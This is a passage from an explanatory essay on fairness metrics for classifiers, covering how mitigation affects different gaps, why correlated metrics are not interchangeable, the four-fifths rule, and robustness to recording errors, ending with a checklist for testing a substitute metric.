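All five ratios moved closer to 1, so targeting error rates appears to have helped with selection rates too. But the Pacific Islander group had only 33 test records, and the intervention also replaced the original model's default threshold with thresholds that ThresholdOptimizer chose to maximise balanced accuracy. If that raised selection rates overall, the ratios could have improved even if the differences between groups did not narrow.

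Something similar happened with data on agricultural loans, where the positive prediction is default. Under the statistical parity constraint, the ratio between partnerships' and corporations' selection rates improved from 0.65 to 1.04, but the largest difference in selection rates between any two business types rose from 0.009 to 0.031. Without the constraint, the model predicted default for about 2% of borrowers. With it, the model predicted default for 16% to 19%, depending on the business type, though only 5% of borrowers actually defaulted.

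Very small groups can also create false disagreements. On COMPAS, the statistical parity gap of a logistic regression seemed to grow from 0.55 to 0.71 under a constraint designed to reduce it. The test set contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Without groups of fewer than 30 people, the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.19. Before concluding that reducing one gap widened another, researchers should check that the second gap does not depend on a few people.

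*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested models trained on synthetic records that protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Equalized odds post-processing and reject option classification, which changes uncertain decisions in favour of the unprivileged group, both lowered the selection-rate and error-rate gaps. The results of calibrated equalized odds post-processing, Pleiss and colleagues' method, varied by dataset and metric.

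Equalizing error rates does not remove the conflict with predictive parity. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) equalizes error rates by randomizing some decisions, then argues that changing the stakes of the classification can remove the remaining conflict by changing how people behave. Post-processing cannot remove the conflict while behaviour stays fixed.

### Sixty pipelines ranked on nine metrics

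An earlier experiment, in *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022), did include predictive values. It combined nine interventions at up to three stages (changing the data, the training and the outputs). Counting the unmitigated model, this gave 60 pipelines, all using linear models. The experiment tested them on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and bank marketing data, and ranked them by the average size of each gap. The next table shows some of the ranks, with 1 for the smallest gap. The published ranking lists only the ten best and ten worst pipelines for each metric, so "middle" means anywhere from 11 to 50.

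| Pipeline | Selection rate | FPR | FNR | FDR | FOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 56 | 51 | Middle | 1 | Middle |
| Calibrated equalized odds post-processing | 60 | 60 | 60 | Middle | 3 |
| Optimized preprocessing, Gerry Fair Classifier and equalized odds post-processing | 1 | 5 | 1 | 59 | Middle |
| Optimized preprocessing, Gerry Fair Classifier and reject option classification | 5 | 2 | 6 | Middle | 8 |
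| Disparate impact remover and Gerry Fair Classifier | 7 | 7 | Middle | 7 | Middle |

Most of the pipelines with the largest selection-rate gaps also have the largest error-rate gaps. Of the ten worst on the selection-rate gap, nine are also among the ten worst on the FPR gap and seven among the ten worst on the FNR gap.

The unmitigated model, however, had the smallest average FDR gap of all 60 pipelines (the FDR gap is the same size as the PPV gap). Six of the ten best pipelines on the selection-rate gap were among the ten worst on the FDR gap. All six used optimized preprocessing, which edits the training data while limiting how much any record changes. Ghai and colleagues had trouble running it on the bank data, so its averages may cover fewer datasets, and the ranks may not be fully comparable. But the unmitigated model also had a smaller average FDR gap than the 39 mitigated pipelines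 without optimized preprocessing, so this problem cannot explain why it ranked first.

The FOR gap conflicts even more clearly with the selection-rate gap. Seven of the ten best pipelines on the FOR gap were among the ten worst on the selection-rate gap, and none of the seven used optimized preprocessing. This agrees with the negative correlations that Ma and colleagues found on Adult and COMPAS. But six of the seven used calibrated equalized odds post-processing, so the seven results are closer to one independent observation than to seven.

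The last two rows of the table show that the gaps do not always conflict. The pipeline with reject option classification was among the ten best on four of the five gaps, although it ranked 57th on the gap in accuracy between groups. The last pipeline did well on the gaps in selection rate, FPR and FDR but ranked 54th on overall accuracy, so reducing several gaps may just mean making the classifier less informative.

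An intervention may shrink a gap by making results worse for one group. On the Adult dataset, Ghai and colleagues found that 10 of the 13 interventions that reduced the FNR gap also raised the FNR for at least one group.

### The gaps that fall together

Gaps in selection rate, TPR and FPR usually fall together when they start large and favour the same group. Most methods narrow them by giving one group more positive decisions and the other fewer, which affects all three. The average odds difference falls with them. PPV and FOR gaps are much less likely to fall with the others, so a team that cares about them has to measure them after mitigation.

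Improving several metrics at once is easier when groups have similar base rates. In *FAIR-CARE*, Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi (2026) tested 12 mitigation methods on seven health datasets, using 11 metrics that include predictive parity and the FOR gap. In their data on Alzheimer's disease, penalizing dependence between predictions and sex improved both equal opportunity and the FOR gap, with an accuracy of 0.83. Optimized preprocessing improved most of the 11 metrics but lowered accuracy from 0.84 to 0.71.

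The base rates in these data were 0.36 for men and 0.34 for women, so the impossibility theorems required hardly any trade-off. Before mitigation, the model that Criscuolo and colleagues used to compare preprocessing methods was within their tolerance of 0.15 on the average value of all 11 metrics. These results provide little evidence about groups whose base rates differ as much as they do in COMPAS or Adult.

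## Using correlations to choose a metric

Correlated fairness metrics may protect different people or depend on different data, and a correlation cannot show whether those differences matter. Reporting or constraining only one of the metrics may therefore miss a difference that matters, even though their gaps often fall together and there are good reasons to want a shorter list.

### The case for fewer metrics

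A long list of metrics can mislead even if each one is sound, because near-duplicates count the same disparity more than once. Suppose an audit of COMPAS reports the gaps in selection rate, TPR, FNR, FPR and PPV, along with the average odds difference, and finds that only the PPV gap passes. The five failures overlap, because the TPR and FNR gaps are always the same size and the average odds difference is calculated from the TPR and FPR gaps.

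Long lists of metrics also make it easy to pick favourable results. In the study by Majumder and colleagues, between 27% and 73% of the 26 metrics failed on each dataset, so a developer could have found several that passed on every dataset. Fixing a short list in advance prevents this kind of selection.

A redundant constraint also slows training without protecting anyone new. Results are also hard to compare if each paper introduces its own metric. The Friedler benchmark recommends adding a measure only if it behaves fundamentally differently from existing ones, so anyone proposing a metric has to show that it does. That seems fair, since they would need only one realistic set of models in which the new metric changes a conclusion.

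Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, argue that the field still needs better measures. Colleagues and reviewers had told them that tools built around a fairness measure would be more valuable than new ways to compute one. They reply that a tool cannot guide a developer well if its measure is too coarse. Of the 20 measures they summarise, only three are defined for several sensitive attributes at once, such as race and sex. This weakens the case for requiring a new measure to behave differently from existing ones on standard benchmarks, because a measure designed for many groups may look redundant when researchers test it on two.

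### What pruning can do

An auditor can safely drop one of two metrics that are equivalent by definition. For complementary rates, such as the TPR and FNR, the gap in one rate is enough. The generalized entropy index and the coefficient of variation always rank models in the same order, so an auditor can drop either one after converting the cut-off. These equivalences follow from the formulas, so they hold for every dataset and don't require a correlation study.

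Correlations can help an organization decide what to monitor between full audits. A lender, for example, knows its selection rates as soon as it makes its decisions, but it learns who repaid only months or years later, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the selection-rate gap and the TPR gap moved together in past audits, a jump in the selection-rate gap is a good reason to hold the next audit early. If the TPR gap turns out not to have grown, the lender has run one unnecessary audit. A steady selection-rate gap is less informative, because the TPR gap may have grown anyway.

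### From correlated to interchangeable

Using one metric in place of another requires much more than a high correlation. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 400 of the men and 250 of the women are qualified. An employer tests five models. Each selects 320 qualified men and 60 unqualified men, so the models differ only in which women they select. In the table, the TPR gap is the women's TPR minus the men's, and the ratio is the women's selection rate divided by the men's.

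| Model | Qualified women selected (of 250) | Unqualified women selected (of 750) | TPR gap | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 30 | −0.08 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 190 | 60 | −0.04 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 200 | 45 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 210 | 60 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 220 | 75 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

The TPR gap and the selection-rate ratio have a Pearson correlation of 0.95. Yet all five models satisfy equal opportunity with a tolerance of 0.10 while falling below the 0.8 limit on the ratio. An employer who checked only the TPR gap would approve all five, including Model 3, which has a perfect score on that measure but selects women at only 64% of the rate for men.

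In models 4 and 5, which group is better off also depends on the metric. Qualified women are more likely to be selected than qualified men, but women overall are less likely to be selected than men.

The employer could try a different cut-off for the TPR gap. On the best-fit line for the five models, the ratio reaches 0.8 when the women's TPR is about 0.11 above the men's. A model that met this cut-off would fail equal opportunity.

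Even a well-chosen cut-off leaves some error. When an analyst predicts one metric from another with the best-fitting line, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the predicted metric, where r is the correlation. This is 31% of the standard deviation for a correlation of 0.95, and 60% for 0.80. Suppose selection-rate gaps have a standard deviation of 0.10 across models, and the predicted gap for a new model is 0.05. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the actual gap will exceed 0.10 about one time in 18 when the correlation is 0.95, and one time in five when it is 0.80. Whether this risk is acceptable depends on how a wrong prediction would affect people.

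### When the substitute becomes the target

A correlation measured on ordinary models may not last once a team starts optimising one of the metrics. In the hiring example, the models that select more women also tend to select more of the qualified women. If that trend continued, a model with a ratio of 0.80 would select about 90% of the qualified women.

But suppose the employer keeps model 1 and adds 94 women picked at random from those it rejected. The ratio rises from 0.55 to 0.80, which meets the target, but the share of qualified women selected rises only from 72% to about 75%.

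Real mitigation methods are less crude, but in the experiments described earlier they often reduced selection-rate gaps without reducing PPV gaps. The problem gets worse when a vendor knows which metric an auditor will check, because the vendor then has a reason to improve that metric and neglect the rest. That incentive did not exist when researchers measured the correlation.

### Different people, different assumptions

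Even if a correlation persisted under optimisation, the two metrics might still relate to different complaints. In lending, statistical parity concerns all applicants in a group, while equal opportunity concerns applicants who would repay but are refused. The FPR gap concerns people who receive loans they will fail to repay, and the PPV gap shows whether approved applicants from each group repay equally often. Equal repayment rates among approved applicants do not address the complaint of a creditworthy applicant who was refused.

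The metrics also rest on different assumptions about the data. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2021) argue in *The (Im)possibility of Fairness* that choosing a fairness metric also means choosing a view of how the data relate to the world. They distinguish what a decision-maker wants to know from what the records contain. For example, a college may want to admit students with potential, but it can only observe things like grades and test scores.

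The essay describes two views of the relation between them:

- **What you see is what you get.** The records preserve people's true relative positions. The same researchers' 2016 preprint, *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, defines this as a limit on distortion: the recorded distance between any two people differs from the true distance by at most a small amount, such as 0.01.
- **We're all equal.** The groups are essentially the same in the qualities that matter for the decision. In a second version, the groups may differ, but the decision-maker should treat them as equal because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of their local school.

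According to the essay, comparing error rates means taking the recorded outcomes as correct, while comparing selection rates means assuming that the groups are equal. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) applies both views to predicting students' results and notes that the views contradict each other whenever the recorded outcomes differ between groups.

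*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of two groups that reoffend equally often but face different chances of arrest for the same crime. Suppose, for instance, that groups C and D have 1,000 members each, and police record 360 reoffenders in C and 240 in D. A classifier flags exactly those people. Measured against the records, it makes no errors and has no gap in TPR, FPR or PPV, but its selection-rate gap is 0.12.

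If the records are accurate, the selection-rate gap reflects a real difference in behaviour. But perhaps 400 people reoffended in each group, and police caught 90% of them in C and 60% in D. The classifier then flags 90% of C's reoffenders and 60% of D's, so the true TPR gap is 0.30 instead of 0. The records are consistent with both accounts, so no correlation calculated from them can show which account is right, and therefore which metric to trust.

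Another possibility, besides the essay's two views, is that police catch offenders unequally and the groups also reoffend at different rates, say 40% in C and 35% in D. Neither equal selection rates nor equal recorded error rates would then be the right target. Evidence about policing could confirm or refute the factual version of "we're all equal", but the other version is a moral judgment about who should bear the burden of unequal circumstances.

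The essay adds that calibration and equal error rates conflict only for people who accept the recorded outcomes, because the conflict would disappear if the true base rates were equal. This is correct in principle but doesn't help an auditor much, because the recorded base rates still differ, so any metrics the auditor calculates from the records will still conflict.

Choosing a mitigation method also involves assumptions. According to the essay, a method that edits people's features before training treats those features as possibly distorted, while a method that changes only the decisions takes the features as given. Two models can therefore have the same values on every metric but rest on different assumptions.

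### The four-fifths rule

Under US employment law, an employer cannot swap the ratio of selection rates for a correlated metric. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The employer in the hiring example could not satisfy this rule by showing that all five models had small TPR gaps.

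Failing the rule does not settle a case. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (*National Law Review*, 2026) explains that a plaintiff must show that a particular selection procedure causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Selection rates matter for the plaintiff's claim, but the employer's defense depends on whether the procedure identifies people who can do the job. The two stages therefore require different evidence, however closely the measures correlate.

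The rule's status is changing. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. In an opinion dated 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, is unconstitutional, and that the Guidelines are too. In its announcement, the department said that the EEOC's guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race.

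The federal personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the four-fifths rule probably remains formally in place, although the Justice Department rejects its legal basis.

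Rescission would not end liability for disparate impact, which is part of Title VII itself. The National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. The Supreme Court may yet change this. Law360's *Employment Authority* describes a disparate-impact case before the court that could affect employment law. The EEOC also proposes to stop requiring employers to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. If employers stopped keeping them, nobody could reliably calculate the selection-rate ratio.

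These legal changes could remove some employers' main reason for calculating the ratio, while employers in states with their own rules could face as much legal risk as before. The changes do not affect how the ratio correlates with other metrics.

### Purpose first, pruning afterwards

After choosing metrics by purpose, one can still use correlations to shorten the list, because a purpose usually identifies a concern without specifying a formula. A bank that worries about refusing creditworthy applicants could compare TPRs by difference or ratio, or compare FNRs by ratio. If these lead to the same decisions across the bank's own models, it can choose one and explain the choice. Correlations are also useful when several estimators are meant to measure the same criterion.

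Dropping a metric is harder to justify when it serves a separate purpose. Suppose a court tracks the FPR gap to protect defendants who would not reoffend, and the PPV gap to check that a high-risk label means the same thing in both groups. If the court stopped tracking the FPR gap, it could not justify that to those defendants by pointing to a correlation of 0.95 between the two gaps in past data.

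Dropping one of the metrics would also save little effort. Once the court has the outcomes it needs to calculate one of these gaps, it can calculate the other with almost no extra work. Extra metrics are a burden mainly when a team constrains them during training. A team can therefore constrain one metric and still report the others, which gives most of the benefit of pruning and shows when the metrics are no longer correlated.

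### Errors in the recorded data

Correlated metrics can also differ in how badly they suffer from errors in the data. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, studied three sources of error:

- **Proxy labels.** The recorded outcome is a poor substitute for the real one. A company may use performance reviews to measure the quality of its employees, for example, although reviews can be discriminatory.
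- **Selection.** The data leave some people out, such as applicants to whom a bank refused a loan.
- **Other policies.** The organisation's own actions change the outcome. A bank that charges one group higher interest makes default more likely in that group, and so may help create the difference in base rates that its model learns.

These problems are common in fairness research. The study's appendix links 12 benchmark datasets to a real decision. All 12 have at least one of the problems, and eight have all three.

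For each source of error, the team drew a causal graph and set a limit, such as at most 5% of outcomes mislabelled, without needing to know which records were wrong. An optimisation program then searched for the largest fairness gap consistent with the graph, the limit and the observed data. They repeated this on 14 datasets, training three kinds of model to satisfy each of six fairness metrics.

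On average, statistical parity was the most robust metric and predictive parity the most fragile. FPR and FNR gaps were in between, and equalized odds was less robust than either because it takes the larger of the two. In one test on Adult that allowed up to 5% of outcomes to be mislabelled and up to 5% of people to be missing, a classifier trained for equalized odds could have had the largest possible gap. These are worst cases, and the typical effect of such errors could be much smaller.

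The order also varied between datasets, so an auditor can't use one ranking to choose a metric for every dataset. Predictive parity was especially fragile on Adult, COMPAS and the bank marketing data. On German Credit, Ricci and the student data, the FNR gap and the gap in negative predictive values tended to be worst.

Robustness is not enough to recommend a metric either. Statistical parity is robust to errors in the outcomes because it doesn't use them. It is just as robust when a company hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another.

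A derivation in the study's appendix shows how one error can affect several metrics. In group A from the running example, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend. Suppose that police miss 100 of these reoffenders, that they miss the same share of those the classifier flagged as of those it did not, and that nobody is falsely recorded as reoffending.

| | True outcomes | Recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
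| Selection rate | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| TPR | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| PPV | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The TPR does not change, because the records miss the same share of flagged and unflagged reoffenders. But 70 correctly flagged people now look like false positives, which raises the FPR and lowers the PPV. If a second group has the same true outcomes and decisions but complete records, the data will show an FPR gap of 0.08 and a PPV gap of 0.16, even though both true gaps are 0. These false gaps grow and shrink together as the share of missed offences changes, so they would correlate almost perfectly. An auditor might take each gap as confirmation of the other, when the missed offences cause both.

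If police instead record every reoffence but also some that never happened, the FPR stays correct but the TPR does not. Both results assume that recording errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. That assumption is doubtful for a tool that uses prior arrests, because people who live in heavily policed areas may be more likely both to be flagged and to be caught. Fawkes and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others one at a time, so that analysts can see which ones affect the result.

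### Judging a new metric by the old ones

Researchers who propose a metric often test it by comparing it with established ones. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, do this for a family of measures based on sparsity, which describes how far a few large values dominate a list of numbers. Most fairness metrics calculate a rate for each group and then report the largest difference between any two groups. Sheng and colleagues keep the rates but replace the largest difference with an index that uses every group:

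index = 1 − (sum of the rates) / √(number of groups × sum of the squared rates)

The index is 0 when all the rates are equal. For statistical parity, the measure is the larger of two indices, one calculated from the groups' selection rates and the other from their rejection rates.

The team compared old and new measures on five classification datasets and two regression datasets, using methods that trade accuracy for fairness. They plotted accuracy against each measure and found that the old and new measures gave similar curves, with the same method performing best under both. They concluded that the new measures capture the characteristics of the old ones, based on the shape of the curves. They did not report a correlation coefficient.

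Some of the agreement follows from the formula. With two groups, the index depends only on the ratio between their rates, so on a dataset like Adult, the new version of statistical parity is a rescaling of that ratio. A ratio of 0.8 gives an index of 0.006, and a ratio of 0.35 gives an index of 0.10. An auditor who applied the usual tolerance of 0.1 to the index would approve very large disparities.

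The largest difference in selection rates and the sparsity index can diverge when there are many groups. Suppose a classifier selects 40% of one group and 20% of another. The largest difference is 0.20 and the index is 0.051. Adding eight more groups with selection rates of 40% leaves the largest difference at 0.20 but lowers the index to 0.012, even though the disadvantaged group's rate is still 20%. Sheng and colleagues found this pattern in simulations where mitigation methods balanced most groups but failed for a few. The largest difference rose sharply, while the sparsity index hardly changed.

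They present this stability partly as an advantage, because the largest difference can take extreme values when a group has very few members. This concern about noise is fair, but an auditor looking for a small group that a model treats badly needs a measure that responds to that group. In their ethics statement, they warn that optimising for sparsity may neglect small or marginalised groups, and that relying on any single measure can hide harms.

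Another problem with the new version of equalized odds is that it averages each group's TPR and FPR before comparing the groups. Like the signed average odds difference, it can therefore be 0 even when equalized odds fails. Benchmarks would reveal this only if they included models whose TPR and FPR gaps cancel.

Agreement with old metrics is therefore a weak test. Sheng and colleagues take similar curves as evidence that their measures work, but where a curve differs they call the new one "more intuitive", so almost no result could have counted against their measures. The Friedler benchmark's requirement that a new measure behave differently is also weak, because a badly designed measure can easily meet it. A better test is to find models on which the old and new metrics disagree and check which metric identifies the people a model harms.

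### Checking whether one metric can stand in for another

A team can use the same approach to test whether one metric can substitute for another in a particular application. The target is the metric the team cares about, and the stand-in is the one it hopes to use instead.

1. **Check that a stand-in is necessary.** If the team already has the data to calculate the target, it should calculate it. A stand-in makes sense mainly when outcomes arrive too late or when the target is too difficult to constrain during training.
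2. **State what each metric is for.** The team should write down whom each metric protects and whether it relies on recorded outcomes. If a law or contract names the target, no stand-in will satisfy it.
3. **Work through the formulas.** If the metrics are equivalent by definition, the team can convert the cut-off and skip the remaining steps. If they only share terms, it should note what has to stay constant for them to agree, such as the groups' base rates.
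4. **Collect realistic models.** These should include every learning method, threshold and mitigation method the team might use, with plenty of models close to the target's cut-off. The team needs past data on which it can calculate both metrics. It should analyse each dataset separately, keep the signs of the gaps, and calculate each metric on a different half of the test set to avoid shared sampling noise.
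5. **Count wrong verdicts.** The team should choose the stand-in's cut-off using some of the models, then apply it to the rest and count those that pass the stand-in but fail the target. In the hiring example, with the usual tolerance, this happens in five models out of five. If it happens in none of 30 models that fail the target, the true miss rate could still be about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, or higher if the models closely resemble one another.
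6. **Optimise the stand-in.** The team should train new models to improve the stand-in, then measure the target again. This tests whether the relation survives the pressure that the team plans to put on it.
7. **Allow for errors in the records.** The team should change a plausible share of the recorded outcomes, by different amounts in each group, and repeat the count of wrong verdicts. If the result depends heavily on a few percent of the records, the stand-in is unsafe.
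8. **Keep checking the target.** When real outcomes arrive, the team should calculate the target and compare it with what the stand-in predicted. It should repeat the whole test if the model type, the groups or their base rates change.
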